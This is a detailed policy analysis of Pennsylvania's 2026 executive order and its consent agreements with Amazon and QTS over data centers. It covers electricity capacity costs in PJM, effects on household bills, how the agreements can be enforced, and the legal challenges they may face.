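The flat penalty in the first four agreements would also cost a small site more per megawatt. A year-long violation would cost about $18,000 per megawatt at a 500-megawatt campus and $304,000 per megawatt at a 30-megawatt one. A small developer should probably still ask for the flat penalty, because a 30-megawatt site that broke its core energy terms would otherwise owe at least $750,000 a day, by Morgan Lewis's reading of the template.

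The industry's case is strongest on the burden on small developers. Most of the other burdens fall on developers that refuse to sign, but this one could keep a willing small developer from signing. DEP could fix much of this by negotiating easier terms for smaller sites, but the first four agreements don't show whether it will, because Amazon and QTS are both large.

### Changing the rules midstream

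Diorio's complaint about timing has some merit. Only 12 weeks passed between the full voluntary standards and the order, and a company that bought land in that time could reasonably have expected to decline the standards and keep the exemption.

The exceptions for earlier applications and well-advanced projects protect some of these companies, but the tax rule applies to anyone who sought the exemption on or after August 18. A developer that already had every DEP permit it needed but had not yet applied for the exemption would still have to sign to get it.

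Amazon and QTS both negotiated easier terms than the template set, which weakens the complaint about "one-size-fits-all" rules. But terms that DEP settles project by project are harder to predict, and Diorio also asked for "clear, predictable" standards. A developer deciding whether to buy land in Pennsylvania now has to guess how much DEP will concede.

The PA Chamber, the state's largest business association, has been more conciliatory. In *Gov. Shapiro Announces Updated GRID Standards for Data Center Development*, its response to the voluntary May standards, it supported all four of Shapiro's aims and said the state could achieve them "without stifling investment and making Pennsylvania less competitive." It did not identify any requirement it wanted the state to drop.

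### What Republicans objected to

Leading Republicans mostly attacked Shapiro for changing his mind, not for being too hard on developers. In an August statement that Columbia Gorge News (2026) published in full, Senate Majority Leader Joe Pittman said that Shapiro wanted to erase his earlier enthusiasm and was "not seriously engaged on this issue." Pittman added that energy development and national security "go hand in hand," which was about as close as he came to defending the industry.

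Pittman's policy positions were in some ways tougher than Shapiro's. He said he was open to letting municipalities impose moratoriums, and pointed out that the Senate had voted to revoke the sales tax exemption altogether before the House rewrote the bill. Ending the exemption would have cost Amazon and QTS more than the order does, because the order lets them keep the exemption if they sign.

Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's opponent in the governor's race, called for a pause on all new data center development, according to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026). Some conservative commentary was closer to the industry's view. The Washington Examiner's *From ‘all in’ to tap the brakes* (2026) described the order as a reversal by a governor who had promised speed, but acknowledged that developers could still build.

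### Whether projects are leaving

The day after the order, several analysts predicted that developers would go elsewhere. Good (2026), a reporter for S&P Global, collected their forecasts:

- BNP Paribas thought that the Pennsylvania order and a similar one in Texas could delay data centers' connections to the grid by "several months."
- BMO Capital Markets called the requirements "a new hurdle for deal-making" just before a period when data centers and power companies were due to negotiate contracts.
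- Mizuho expected some investors to avoid the state, and asked whether delayed projects would "return once the coast clears."
- Evercore said that the ban on nondisclosure agreements "erodes commercial confidentiality."

None of the analysts in Good's report named a project that was leaving. Morgan Lewis said only that the delay "may cause some developers to reconsider" because they need sites that already have power and approvals.

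Investors took the order seriously. Talen's shares fell 11 percent on the day Shapiro signed it, and those of two other power companies, Vistra and Constellation, fell about 4 percent. But these companies own existing plants, and the template steers developers toward new ones, so the shares may have fallen because investors expected fewer contracts for old plants, even if every data center stayed.

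There is little evidence from the months since then. It is hard to find a developer that has publicly blamed the order for withdrawing a project, but a developer that holds only an option on farmland can withdraw without announcing it. Trackers listed between 11 and 20 cancelled, suspended, withdrawn or rejected projects in October, but those totals do not show whether the order played any part.

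DEP had more projects in permitting in November than in August, so the permit figures show no sign that developers are rushing to leave. This is mildly encouraging for the state, though some of those developers may have been too far along to move.

The agreements with Amazon and QTS are better evidence, because both companies had the money to build elsewhere and signed anyway. But they don't settle the matter, because Amazon had already built in Falls Township and could not move that work to Ohio.

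A developer that did want to leave would find that other states have also become less welcoming. Power Magazine described several of the changes:

- **New York** imposed a temporary moratorium in July on certain approvals for data centers of 50 megawatts or more.
- **Illinois** stopped processing new agreements under its data center incentive program.
- **Texas** ordered audits of projects seeking to connect to its grid.
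- **Florida** required large data centers to pay the full cost of their electric service.

Ohio's governor ordered a pause on new data center tax exemptions, and Good listed Virginia's governor among those scrutinizing the industry. These actions don't make the states equally strict. A company that mainly objected to Pennsylvania's clean energy share, for instance, might still prefer Florida.

Shapiro seems willing to lose some projects. At the signing, he said developers that cannot accept the requirements "should stop considering Pennsylvania a home for their project" (Downard, 2026, *Gov. Shapiro Signs Data Center Executive Order*). Diorio replied that the industry supported 129,600 jobs in the state in 2024 and generated $1.9 billion in state and local taxes. Those figures describe data centers that predate the AI campuses, so they are of little use for estimating how many jobs the order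 puts at risk.

If projects moved to Ohio or Virginia, Pennsylvania would lose the construction work and local taxes but still bear some of the costs. Both states are in PJM's territory, so a data center there can still raise the price of capacity for customers in Pennsylvania. It also would not be subject to Shapiro's requirement to bring new power.

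## Whether the agreements keep data center costs off household bills

In December 2026, the month DEP announced the agreements, PECO raised the price of its default electricity supply to 12.965 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total monthly bill for a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours will rise by about $8.91, or 5.36 percent, Edwards reported in *Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers* (2026).

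The headline makes a stronger claim than PECO did. The company blamed growing demand and power plant closures, and told Edwards that it "cannot attribute a specific portion" of the increase to data centers. A spokesperson for PJM, the grid operator, pointed to data centers more directly, saying they had added a great deal of demand and supply had not kept up.

A data center can raise other customers' bills in three ways. The Amazon and QTS agreements partly address each one but leave much to PJM, the PUC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM's markets and long-distance transmission.

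| Cost | What the agreements cover | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | New generation for Kline and QTS; a payment to customers for Amazon's Salem and Falls sites | PJM and FERC; the PUC for how utilities pass on some costs |
| Wholesale energy | The same new generation, which may not run when the data center needs it | PJM and FERC |
| Lines and substations | The companies pay the full cost of what their projects need | The PUC for local service; FERC for transmission |

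### What has happened to capacity prices

PJM buys capacity for one year at a time, from June to May, normally about three years ahead. The price per megawatt-day is what a power plant earns for keeping one megawatt available for one day. The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The last column applies them to a hypothetical household that uses 2 kilowatts when the region's demand peaks.

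| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Household's cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $21 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $197 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $240 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $243 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $237 |

The first price was unusually low, so part of the jump is a return to more normal levels. But the last three prices would have been higher without the price cap that Shapiro negotiated. Power Magazine reported that PJM simulated its July 2026 auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 and total charges of about $29.7 billion, instead of $16.4 billion. At that price, the household in the table would have paid about $405.

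The cap therefore saves this household about $168 a year, but it does not get new power plants built. In July, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts from power plants and customers who agreed to cut their use, according to PJM (2026). That left the region 6,831 megawatts short. "The current system doesn't work to bring online new capacity," Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy said in Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026).

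### How much of the increase is due to data centers

Joseph Bowring, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $6.3 billion (38 percent) of the $16.4 billion cost of July's capacity auction to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). For the previous auction, in December 2025, he attributed $6.5 billion to data centers. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported.

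These figures measure the increase in total charges, including what data centers pay for their own capacity, so they are not the extra amount that households pay. In the earlier example with 80 units of capacity for existing customers and 20 for data centers, total charges rise by $7,000, of which data centers pay $3,000 and existing customers pay $4,000.

That division depends on the data centers opening. If PJM buys capacity for a campus that never opens, other customers have to cover its share.

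The $16.4 billion also overstates what customers will pay for capacity at auction prices. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, pointed out that some of these utilities own power plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

Morgan Lewis listed several other causes of the increase, including plant closures, higher fuel costs, delays in connecting new plants and changes in how much capacity PJM credits to each plant. These causes overlap with data center demand. If fewer old plants had closed, the same data centers would have raised the price by less, so no single percentage can measure their share of the increase. Still, the monitor's estimates are large enough that data centers are very likely one of the main causes.

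### When the agreements could affect capacity prices

PJM has already held its main auctions for every year through May 2029. The agreements came too late to change those prices.

The agreements may not change the next capacity price much either, because the price cap also applies to 2029–30. When the region is thousands of megawatts short, a few hundred megawatts of new supply probably won't bring the price below the cap. For the same reason, a new data center without its own supply might not raise the price while the cap applies, but it would make the shortage worse.

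New power plants for Kline and QTS could matter more from June 2030, when the cap is due to end. If the two companies add as much capacity as their data centers need, the balance between supply and demand should stay roughly the same. Other customers would avoid a further increase, but they would still pay the existing one.

### Whether "new" power is additional

A data center can buy power from a new plant without adding to the region's supply if the plant would have been built anyway. Suppose a company has already borrowed the money for a 500-megawatt gas plant and started construction when QTS signs a contract for the plant's output. The region then gains 500 megawatts of demand but no supply beyond what was already planned.

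A contract adds more if the plant's owner needed it to get a loan. Lenders like long contracts with rich customers, while PJM's capped auctions guarantee a price for only one year at a time. A long contract with Amazon or QTS could therefore make a real difference to whether a plant goes ahead.

To check this, DEP would need to know when the plant's owner committed to building it and whether the data center's contract was part of that decision. Trinity Consultants' *Pennsylvania Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Plan for AI Data Center Development* says the template asks for documents showing that the capacity a developer has secured covers its peak demand and yearly use. Those documents would show that the developer has secured enough power, but not necessarily that anyone built a plant because of the contract.

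The location of new power plants is less of a concern for now. In PJM's simulation without the cap, only northern Illinois had a different capacity price from the rest of the region. A new plant in western Pennsylvania, or even in Ohio, could lower capacity prices in Philadelphia nearly as much as one next to the data center, though this may change if transmission lines become more crowded.

### The years before a new plant opens

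Developers can often build a data center faster than a power company can build a large plant, which needs equipment, permits and a connection to the grid. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blamed an earlier shortage on both the "unprecedented surge in data center load" and "global supply chain friction."

If a 300-megawatt data center opened in 2028 and its power plant in 2031, the rest of the grid would have to supply the data center for three years. The data center would pay for the power it used, but it would leave less spare capacity for everyone else and could raise wholesale energy prices during that time. The new plant would not compensate other customers for either effect.

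A developer could narrow the gap by opening its buildings in stages or installing large batteries, which usually take less time to build than gas plants. In its announcement, DEP did not mention any such arrangement for Kline or QTS, or say whether the new generation must be running before the data centers open. That timing may be the most important detail to look for in the signed agreements, because a promise of power in 2032 is worth much less to households than one for 2028.

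Federal rules do not fill the gap. The market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it had enough power lines and plants to serve them reliably. FERC unanimously refused, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM's existing rules were unreasonable, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's grid reliability council.

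PJM has since proposed to study new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). This could bring their opening dates closer together, but it would not shorten the wait for a turbine. PJM filed the proposal in November and needs FERC's approval.

### Power from a plant that already runs

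Among Amazon's older sites, the Salem campus will have power when it needs it because the Susquehanna nuclear plant is already running, but the plant adds no new supply.

The plant can produce about 2,500 megawatts, and Amazon's contract with Talen covers up to 1,920 of them. If Amazon used the full amount, about 580 megawatts would be left for other customers.

Buying from an existing plant can help if the plant would otherwise have closed. Closure seems unlikely here, since capacity prices are more than ten times their 2024–25 level.

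Amazon originally wanted to take up to 480 megawatts directly from the plant instead of through PJM's transmission grid. FERC rejected that plan in November 2024, as Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan* explained. Whether Amazon uses the grid affects who pays for transmission lines, but it makes little difference to capacity, because the plant's power goes to Amazon either way.

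Households would therefore be better protected from the costs of Kline and the QTS campus, if the new plants open on time and would not have been built anyway. For Salem and Falls, that protection depends mainly on the $300 million.

### Wholesale energy prices

Besides capacity, customers pay for the electricity itself. PJM runs the cheapest available plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs generally sets the price for all of them. Suppose an efficient gas plant can meet the last of the demand for $35 a megawatt-hour, but a new data center requires PJM to turn on an older plant that costs $60. Customers across the area may then pay $60 a megawatt-hour during that hour, even though the data center uses only a small part of the power.

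A new plant can bring the price back down, but only in the hours when it runs. The template matches energy use only over a whole year, so the new supply does not have to run when prices are highest. A new gas plant could help in any season, though it would add to the demand for gas, which other power plants and many homes also need.

Bowring told Utility Dive that data centers had already raised energy and transmission costs as well as capacity costs, but he gave no figures for energy or transmission. It is therefore hard to say how much data centers have raised energy prices, or how much of that increase the agreements would prevent.

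### Lines and substations

The agreements probably protect households best from the cost of power lines and substations, because a utility can usually identify the equipment a data center needs and bill the data center's owner for it. DEP said Amazon and QTS would pay the full cost. Facilities Dive reported that FERC has also approved an agreement between Amazon and PECO on how Amazon will pay for grid upgrades for its Falls Township site.

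The market monitor wanted FERC to also consider how the Falls data center would affect capacity and energy costs. FERC said that was outside the scope of the case because the agreement "does not address the generation capacity necessary to serve the data center." So the data center could raise the supply price for PECO's customers even if Amazon kept every promise in its agreement with PECO.

In its presentation on Falls Township, Amazon cited a study by E3, an energy consultancy, which found that Amazon's data centers bring in at least as much revenue as they cost to serve. That may well be right, but a data center can cover its own costs and still raise the price other customers pay for capacity, so the study is limited evidence that household bills won't rise.

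A large customer can lower other customers' delivery bills. If a transmission system costs $1 billion a year to run and a new data center pays 5 percent of that, the remaining customers save $50 million a year. That saving shrinks or disappears if the data center needs expensive new lines and does not pay for them.

Pennsylvania's main rules on this are voluntary. On April 30, 2026, the PUC voted to approve a model tariff, a set of standard terms that utilities can use for very large customers. PA Environment Digest's *PA Public Utility Commission Moves To Protect Consumers* (2026) published an account by the Environmental Defense Fund, written before the final text was out. Based on what the commissioners said at the vote, the main terms were:

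- Large customers would pay in advance for the lines and substations that utilities build to serve them.
- Contracts between utilities and large customers would have to meet minimum standards.
- Large customers could build some of the upgrades themselves.
- They would contribute to programs that help low-income customers with their bills.

The model tariff does not bind utilities. Each utility has to propose its own version to the PUC in a separate case. The model matters more for developers that sign a consent agreement, because the agreement template requires their utility contracts to be at least as strict as the model.

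The Environmental Defense Fund welcomed the requirement to pay in advance but worried about an exception for projects that a utility had "already planned" before a customer asked for service. Suppose PPL decides in 2025 to build a $200 million line because it expects data centers to come to Luzerne County, and a developer applies for service in 2026. The developer might not have to pay for the line, depending on how the PUC defines "already planned."

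PA Environment Digest reported that Pennsylvania utilities pursued roughly $500 million in transmission investments tied to large customers in 2024. One PPL line in Luzerne County, intended to serve data centers, involves condemning 30 properties. When several campuses share a line like this, it is harder to decide how much of the cost each one caused.

FERC sets the rules for long-distance lines. In June 2026, it ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or change how large customers connect and pay for upgrades, according to the law firm White & Case. The orders apply to customers that draw more than 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network, Howland wrote in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). A signed consent agreement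 could help because it makes the developer responsible for the costs its project causes, but someone still has to trace a distant upgrade back to the project.

### Data centers that bring no power

Even if Amazon and QTS add all the supply they need, Pennsylvanians can still pay more because of data centers whose developers never signed such agreements, including those in other PJM states. PJM tried to address this by letting new data centers connect without new supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short.

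FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan in October 2026. It found that PJM was intruding on the states' authority and that the plan appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM can still change how it tracks large new customers, Breslin reported in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026).

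FERC's decision left the question largely to the states, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) noted. This makes Shapiro's own proposal to cut off data centers first more important, though the proposal still depends on the PUC. PECO is somewhat sympathetic to the idea and wants large new users either to add capacity or to be able to reduce their demand.

The proposal makes an exception for data centers with enough new capacity. Amazon's Kline site and the QTS campus might qualify, but Amazon's Salem and Falls sites might not, because a contract with an existing nuclear plant adds no capacity.

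A cut-off rule would mainly protect households from blackouts. It would lower their bills only if PJM also bought less capacity for data centers that could be cut off. Otherwise, customers would keep paying for power plants to cover demand that the utility was prepared to drop.

### The backstop auction

PJM's other plan, the one-time backstop auction for new capacity, has had a difficult year:

- **July 31:** PJM asked FERC to approve the auction. It acknowledged that the plan depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).
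- **September 29:** FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, called for written arguments and encouraged PJM to file a new version, Duwve, an energy lawyer, explained. PJM had been due to start taking offers the next day. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess," Howland reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026).
- **October 8:** The federal Energy Department urged PJM to make large new users pay for the power plants and lines they need, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026).
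- **October 29:** PJM filed an amended plan. It would take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and publish the results on May 10.

Under the amended plan, PJM would sign contracts for up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM would divide the cost among areas based on how much their large customers' demand grows between summer 2026 and 2028–29.

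PJM would charge utilities and electricity suppliers, not data centers directly. If large customers caused all the growth in PECO's area, PJM would assign a large charge to that area, and households there could still end up paying part of it. Shapiro's energy counsel has to persuade the PUC to prevent that.

The size of the bill is very uncertain. PJM originally planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers so much that PJM might need only 630, analysts at Jefferies said in Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). At the highest average price, the yearly cost would be:

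6,800 megawatts × $555 × 365 days = about $1.38 billion

630 megawatts × $555 × 365 days = about $128 million

PJM would further reduce the purchase by subtracting any qualifying new contracts between data centers and power companies. If the new supply for Kline and QTS qualifies, the agreements could save customers money this way before the price cap ends.

The lower forecasts also raise doubts about the regular auctions, because PJM bought capacity for 2028–29 using forecasts that utilities have since cut. Even with the lower figures, the region might have been short enough of capacity to hit the price cap, so it is hard to know whether customers overpaid. State consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland's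 *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). As of November 19, PJM still planned to hold the auction in December.

Bowring would prefer to keep data centers out of the regular auction permanently. They would arrange their own power or, if they couldn't, buy it in separate auctions under 15-year contracts. He told Utility Dive that without separate auctions, Amazon and the other technology companies could not keep their White House pledge. His argument is most convincing for data centers that add no power supply of their own. A data center that added enough, on time, would achieve much of what he wants without a separate auction.

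### What the $300 million is worth to a household

PECO has about 1.7 million customers and PPL about 1.5 million. If Amazon divided its money equally among them, each would get:

$60 million a year ÷ 3.2 million customers = $18.75 a year, or about $1.56 a month

This would cover less than a fifth of December's $8.91 increase for the PECO household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month. The price cap saves the household in the capacity table about nine times as much.

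If Amazon gave all the money to 300,000 low-income households, each would get $200 a year, or nearly $17 a month. That would more than cover the December increase, but over 2.8 million other customers would get nothing. An equal credit would give something back to everyone whose bill the data centers might raise.

At the backstop auction's highest average price, the pledged $60 million a year would pay for about 296 megawatts of new capacity. Amazon's contract with Talen covers up to 1,920 megawatts. Replacing all 1,920 megawatts at the same price would cost about $389 million a year, more than the pledge's five-year total.

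This comparison is rough. Amazon may not use all 1,920 megawatts in Salem Township, and PJM might pay less than $555, but the comparison also leaves out whatever power the Falls campus needs. Unless Amazon's demand is far below what it has contracted for, the $300 million looks like a modest price for not having to bring new power. The payments also stop after five years, while the Talen contract runs until 2042.

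## Whether the agreements can be enforced and will last

Amazon and QTS don't have to reach the full 32 percent clean energy share until 2036. Shapiro won reelection in November 2026, but his second term ends in January 2031 and he can't run for a third in a row. A later governor will therefore decide how hard to press the companies to meet that target. Shapiro could leave sooner, since Axios counted him among the Democrats hoping to run for president. Lieutenant Governor Austin Davis, who would take over if Shapiro left early, supported the order.

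A governor can amend or rescind Executive Order 2026-05 without the legislature. The agreements are separate contracts, so they would probably outlast the order.

### What would survive without the order

| Rule | Where it comes from | If a governor rescinded the order |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's and QTS's duties and daily penalties | The signed agreements | Would probably continue |
| Requirements that DEP has written into permits | The permits | Would continue unless DEP changed the permits |
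| Slower permits for developers that don't sign | The order | Would end |
| Consent agreement needed for the sales tax exemption | Revenue Department guidelines based on the order | The department could drop it |
| Annual energy and water reports | The Fiscal Code, a state law | Would continue |

Rescinding the order would leave Amazon and QTS with duties that their competitors could avoid. Both companies would then have a good reason to ask DEP to release them, and a DEP secretary chosen by the new governor might agree.

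### Who can change an agreement

The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) did not say in its December announcement how long the agreements last or how the two sides would change them. The best guide is DEP's *Consent Order and Agreement* (2023), its general model for such contracts. DEP wrote the model mainly for companies that have already broken environmental laws, so the data center agreements may differ from it.

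Under the general model, both sides must sign any change. A future DEP could not on its own cancel or add to a company's duties under the agreement, but DEP and the company could together weaken the terms without a public hearing.

The model agreement leaves the end date blank. An agreement can end on a fixed date or when DEP decides that the company has done what it promised. If the clean energy duty ended once a company reached the 32 percent share, the company could go back to using more gas the following year.

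Selling the site does not end the duties, and only DEP can release the seller from them. The seller must give the buyer a copy of the agreement and notify DEP at least 30 days before the sale. The data center template has a similar rule, which also covers tenants.

The general model has no "force majeure" clause, which would excuse a company for delays it could not control. Amazon and QTS had good reason to ask for one. If a turbine arrived two years late and QTS missed a deadline for new power, such a clause might spare it the penalty. Without the clause, QTS would owe about $18 million even if the manufacturer was at fault.

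Under the model, DEP can reject a document that a company has to submit and require a revised version. Once DEP approves the document, it becomes part of the agreement, and DEP can enforce it. Amazon's proposal for spending its $300 million could be handled the same way. But a promise that a company made at a public meeting would not be binding unless it also appeared in the agreement.

### Who can enforce an agreement

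DEP is the main enforcer. Under DEP's general model, a company gives up its right to appeal the agency's decisions to the Environmental Hearing Board, including a notice that it owes penalties. The company can still refuse to pay and defend itself when DEP takes it to court, so it could delay payment for some time.

Townships and counties can enforce their own community benefit agreements, which are separate contracts. If Amazon failed to pay Schuylkill County the $15.5 million it promised, for example, the county could presumably sue without waiting for DEP.

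Residents have less power to enforce the agreements. The executive order gives nobody a right to sue, and Fair Shake and PennFuture advised residents to complain to DEP if a company breaks its agreement. Residents may be able to sue over water pollution, because Pennsylvania's Clean Streams Law lets people harmed by a violation sue to enforce DEP orders issued under it. They would have a much weaker case over unfilled jobs or a missing power plant.

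Neighbors could also challenge an agreement as too lenient, because the companies' waivers do not bind them. People generally have 30 days to appeal a DEP decision. No appeal had been reported by early December, but the agreements were only days old.

### What a violation would cost

At $25,000 a day, a year-long violation would cost about $9.1 million, or 3.7 percent of the $250 million minimum investment at each site. If the template's top penalty is $100,000 a day for the whole site, as Bockis and colleagues reported, the same violation could have cost $36.5 million, or 14.6 percent.

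The lower penalty is probably large enough to make companies keep some promises. A company 20 jobs short could hire 20 people at $100,000 each for $2 million a year, far less than the penalty.

New power is much more expensive. Suppose the 500-megawatt campus from earlier sections has agreed to pay $555 per megawatt-day for new capacity, the highest average price in PJM's planned backstop auction. It could instead break its promise and rely on ordinary capacity at the latest auction price of $325:

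500 megawatts × ($555 − $325) = $115,000 saved a day

After paying the $25,000 penalty, the campus would still be $90,000 a day better off. Even a flat $100,000 penalty would leave it slightly ahead. But by Morgan Lewis's reading, the template's minimum penalty for breaking a core energy term would be $12.5 million a day for this campus, far more than it would gain. Actual prices will differ, and a company may not be able to get out of its power contract, but the flat penalty looks too small to deter companies from breaking the most expensive promise in the agreements.

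DEP may be able to count violations separately. Its general model sets a penalty "per day for each violation," so a company that missed both its jobs target and its clean energy share would owe $50,000 a day rather than $25,000. DEP's announcement, as PA Environment Digest reproduced it, gave the penalty as $25,000 a day "for any violation," which probably means the same thing. It is less clear what counts as one violation. If a company fell 30 jobs short of a promised 50, DEP could conceivably claim 30 violations, but a court would more likely find only one.

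Under the general model, paying a fine doesn't release a company from its duties. DEP can accept the money and still ask a court to make the company comply, but it can't impose a second civil penalty for a violation the company has already paid for.

### Permits and tax as leverage

DEP can also pressure a company by delaying or revoking its permits. Fair Shake and PennFuture said a data center can lose millions of dollars every day it does not operate. At $2 million a day, a five-day delay would cost more than a year of penalties for one violation.

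This threat is strongest early in a project. DEP has less left to withhold in Falls Township, where it has already approved the backup generators, than in Kline Township, where the project is newer. Amazon still needs long-term operating permits for the Falls Township project.

DEP might also struggle to justify refusing a permit over an unrelated promise. If QTS met every legal requirement for a wastewater permit but had created fewer permanent jobs than it promised, it could argue that the jobs had nothing to do with wastewater. To strengthen DEP's position, the order makes the GRID Requirements permit conditions, but only "to the extent permitted by law."

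The threat of losing the tax exemption may be the best deterrent. If the Revenue Department recovered the tax on $1 billion of equipment, the company would owe $60 million, about as much as six and a half years of penalties for one violation. But this threat depends on the order and the guidelines, so a future governor could remove it without changing the agreements.

### Whether DEP can require jobs and power plants

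Most of the detailed legal doubts come from law firms that advise developers. John Quigley, who does not work for one of these firms, also has doubts. He led DEP under Shapiro's predecessor, Tom Wolf, also a Democrat. "The question of the governor's authority isn't necessarily set," he told Swift (2026) in *New Shapiro order could face challenges*.

DEP gets its powers from laws about pollution and natural resources. Under its general model, DEP must name the law that authorizes each order. The Clean Streams Law is an obvious basis for terms about wastewater, but it is hard to see how that law would let DEP require 50 permanent jobs or a new power plant.

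DEP's position is much stronger because Amazon and QTS chose to sign, and the template has companies give up their right to challenge its content. But a company's consent generally can't give an agency a power that the legislature never gave it. If DEP fined QTS for unfilled jobs, QTS might argue this in court, and DEP could reply that it was enforcing a contract. Even if QTS won, the rest of the agreement would stay in force under the general model.

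Reed Smith raised a different problem, under the U.S. Constitution. When a government demands land or money in return for a permit, the demand must be closely connected and roughly proportionate to the project's effects. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a Florida agency that wanted a landowner to pay for work on public wetlands elsewhere.

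Payment for a substation that a data center needs would easily pass this test. Money for farmland preservation or local nonprofits might not, unless the state could tie it to the project's effects. The state's best argument is that developers can refuse and still get their permits. A court would then have to decide whether a much longer wait for those permits is a penalty for refusing.

### Permit deadlines and local approval

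Some laws set deadlines for DEP to decide on applications. K&L Gates cited certain air quality permits as an example and said the deadlines fit poorly with the order's rules for developers that don't sign.

Suppose a law gives DEP 60 days to decide on an air permit, but the developer needs another year to get its township's approval. Under the order, DEP can't start its review until then. It must either miss the legal deadline or deny the application without reviewing it, and the developer can appeal that denial as unlawful.

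The order does not override state or federal law, so the deadline should prevail. This makes it harder for a developer to have the whole order thrown out, but easier to get an exception for a particular permit. Developers that sign have less reason to sue, but they could face the same conflict because DEP can't issue their permits before local approval either.

The state has some legal support for putting local approval first. In the preamble to the order, Shapiro cited a planning law under which agencies "shall consider and may rely upon" local plans and zoning when they review permits. That wording lets DEP take a township's decision into account, but it does not clearly let DEP refuse to review an application until the township has made one.

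Reed Smith also questioned the requirement that a project match the local comprehensive plan. Pennsylvania courts generally treat these plans as guides, while zoning is binding. A project could therefore comply with zoning and still fail DEP's test because an old plan designates the site as farmland.

### The tax exemption

The tax rule is probably the easiest part of the order to challenge. The legislature created the exemption and decided who qualifies. Shapiro relied on the Revenue Department's authority to set forms and procedures, but a consent agreement with $250 million in investment and new power goes well beyond a form. Quigley questioned whether a governor can change a program that the legislature enacted.

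A developer could test the rule by applying for the exemption without an agreement. If the department refused even though the developer met every condition in the tax law, the developer could appeal, with a definite amount of money at stake.

The order has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of it in force if a court strikes down one part. Such clauses are unusual in executive orders, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took this one as a sign that the administration was ready for lawsuits. If a court struck down only the tax rule, the permit rules would remain, but developers would have much less reason to sign.

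No developer appears to have sued over the order by early December. A developer may prefer to negotiate, as Amazon and QTS did, or wait to sue until DEP delays or denies a permit.

### The Environmental Rights Amendment

Since 1971, Pennsylvania's constitution has guaranteed a right to clean air, pure water and the preservation of the environment's natural, scenic, historic and esthetic values. Courts gave this Environmental Rights Amendment little force for decades, but the state Supreme Court has strengthened it in recent years. Under those rulings, a state action that complies with environmental statutes can still be unconstitutional if it "unreasonably impairs" the right, Helbing (2026) explained in *Data center projects in Pa. face stronger scrutiny after Shapiro’s executive order*.

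Helbing, who directs an energy law center at Penn State, thinks the state could use the amendment to defend the order. Judges would have to weigh the public's right to a clean environment against developers' property rights and their right to a fair process. This defense would work best for the water and air terms. It would do little to support the jobs minimums, and the amendment probably doesn't let a governor add conditions to a tax law.

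Opponents could use the amendment too. Bockis and colleagues asked whether the state meets its constitutional duty when DEP waits for a township's decision before reviewing a project's environmental effects. That concern applies mainly to developers that don't sign, since DEP can review applications earlier for those that do.

In an August letter to Shapiro, the environmental groups Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA (2026) pointed out that state officials are trustees of Pennsylvania's natural resources, and said the order ignored greenhouse gases, light pollution and electronic waste. They also worried that if DEP finishes its review early, it could issue permits as soon as a township approves a project, and residents would have to appeal both decisions at once.

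### Building without signing

A developer that refuses the GRID Requirements can still build by taking the slower permit route. *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (Meyer, 2026) describes Shapiro as "betting they won't" in a headline.

Such a developer avoids all the template's extra requirements, including those for new power and public air monitors, but must still follow existing pollution laws and local zoning.

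For a large AI campus, losing the tax exemption could easily outweigh these savings. A campus with $10 billion of eligible equipment would give up $600 million. A landlord that only puts up buildings has less equipment of its own, but its tenants would lose the exemption on their servers and might insist that the landlord sign.

Refusing makes more sense for a developer with patient lenders, cheap land and relatively little equipment. Many more developers would find refusing attractive if a court struck down the tax rule.

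A developer could also try to stay below the 25-megawatt limit, perhaps by proposing two 20-megawatt data centers next to each other. The order has no explicit rule for counting neighboring sites together. DEP would probably treat an obvious pair as one project, but a developer with two companies and two sets of plans might be able to argue that they are separate. The tax rule would still apply, because it has no size limit.

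### The bills and the 2026 elections

A law would settle many of these doubts. A later governor could not rescind it alone, and it could give DEP clear authority over jobs and power supply, change the permit deadlines and make the tax condition part of the tax code.

The House passed the GRID standards as House Bill 2650 in June 2026, with what Shapiro called bipartisan support, according to Power Magazine. The bill then stalled in the Senate and lapsed when the two-year legislative session ended on November 30, so supporters will have to start again in 2027.

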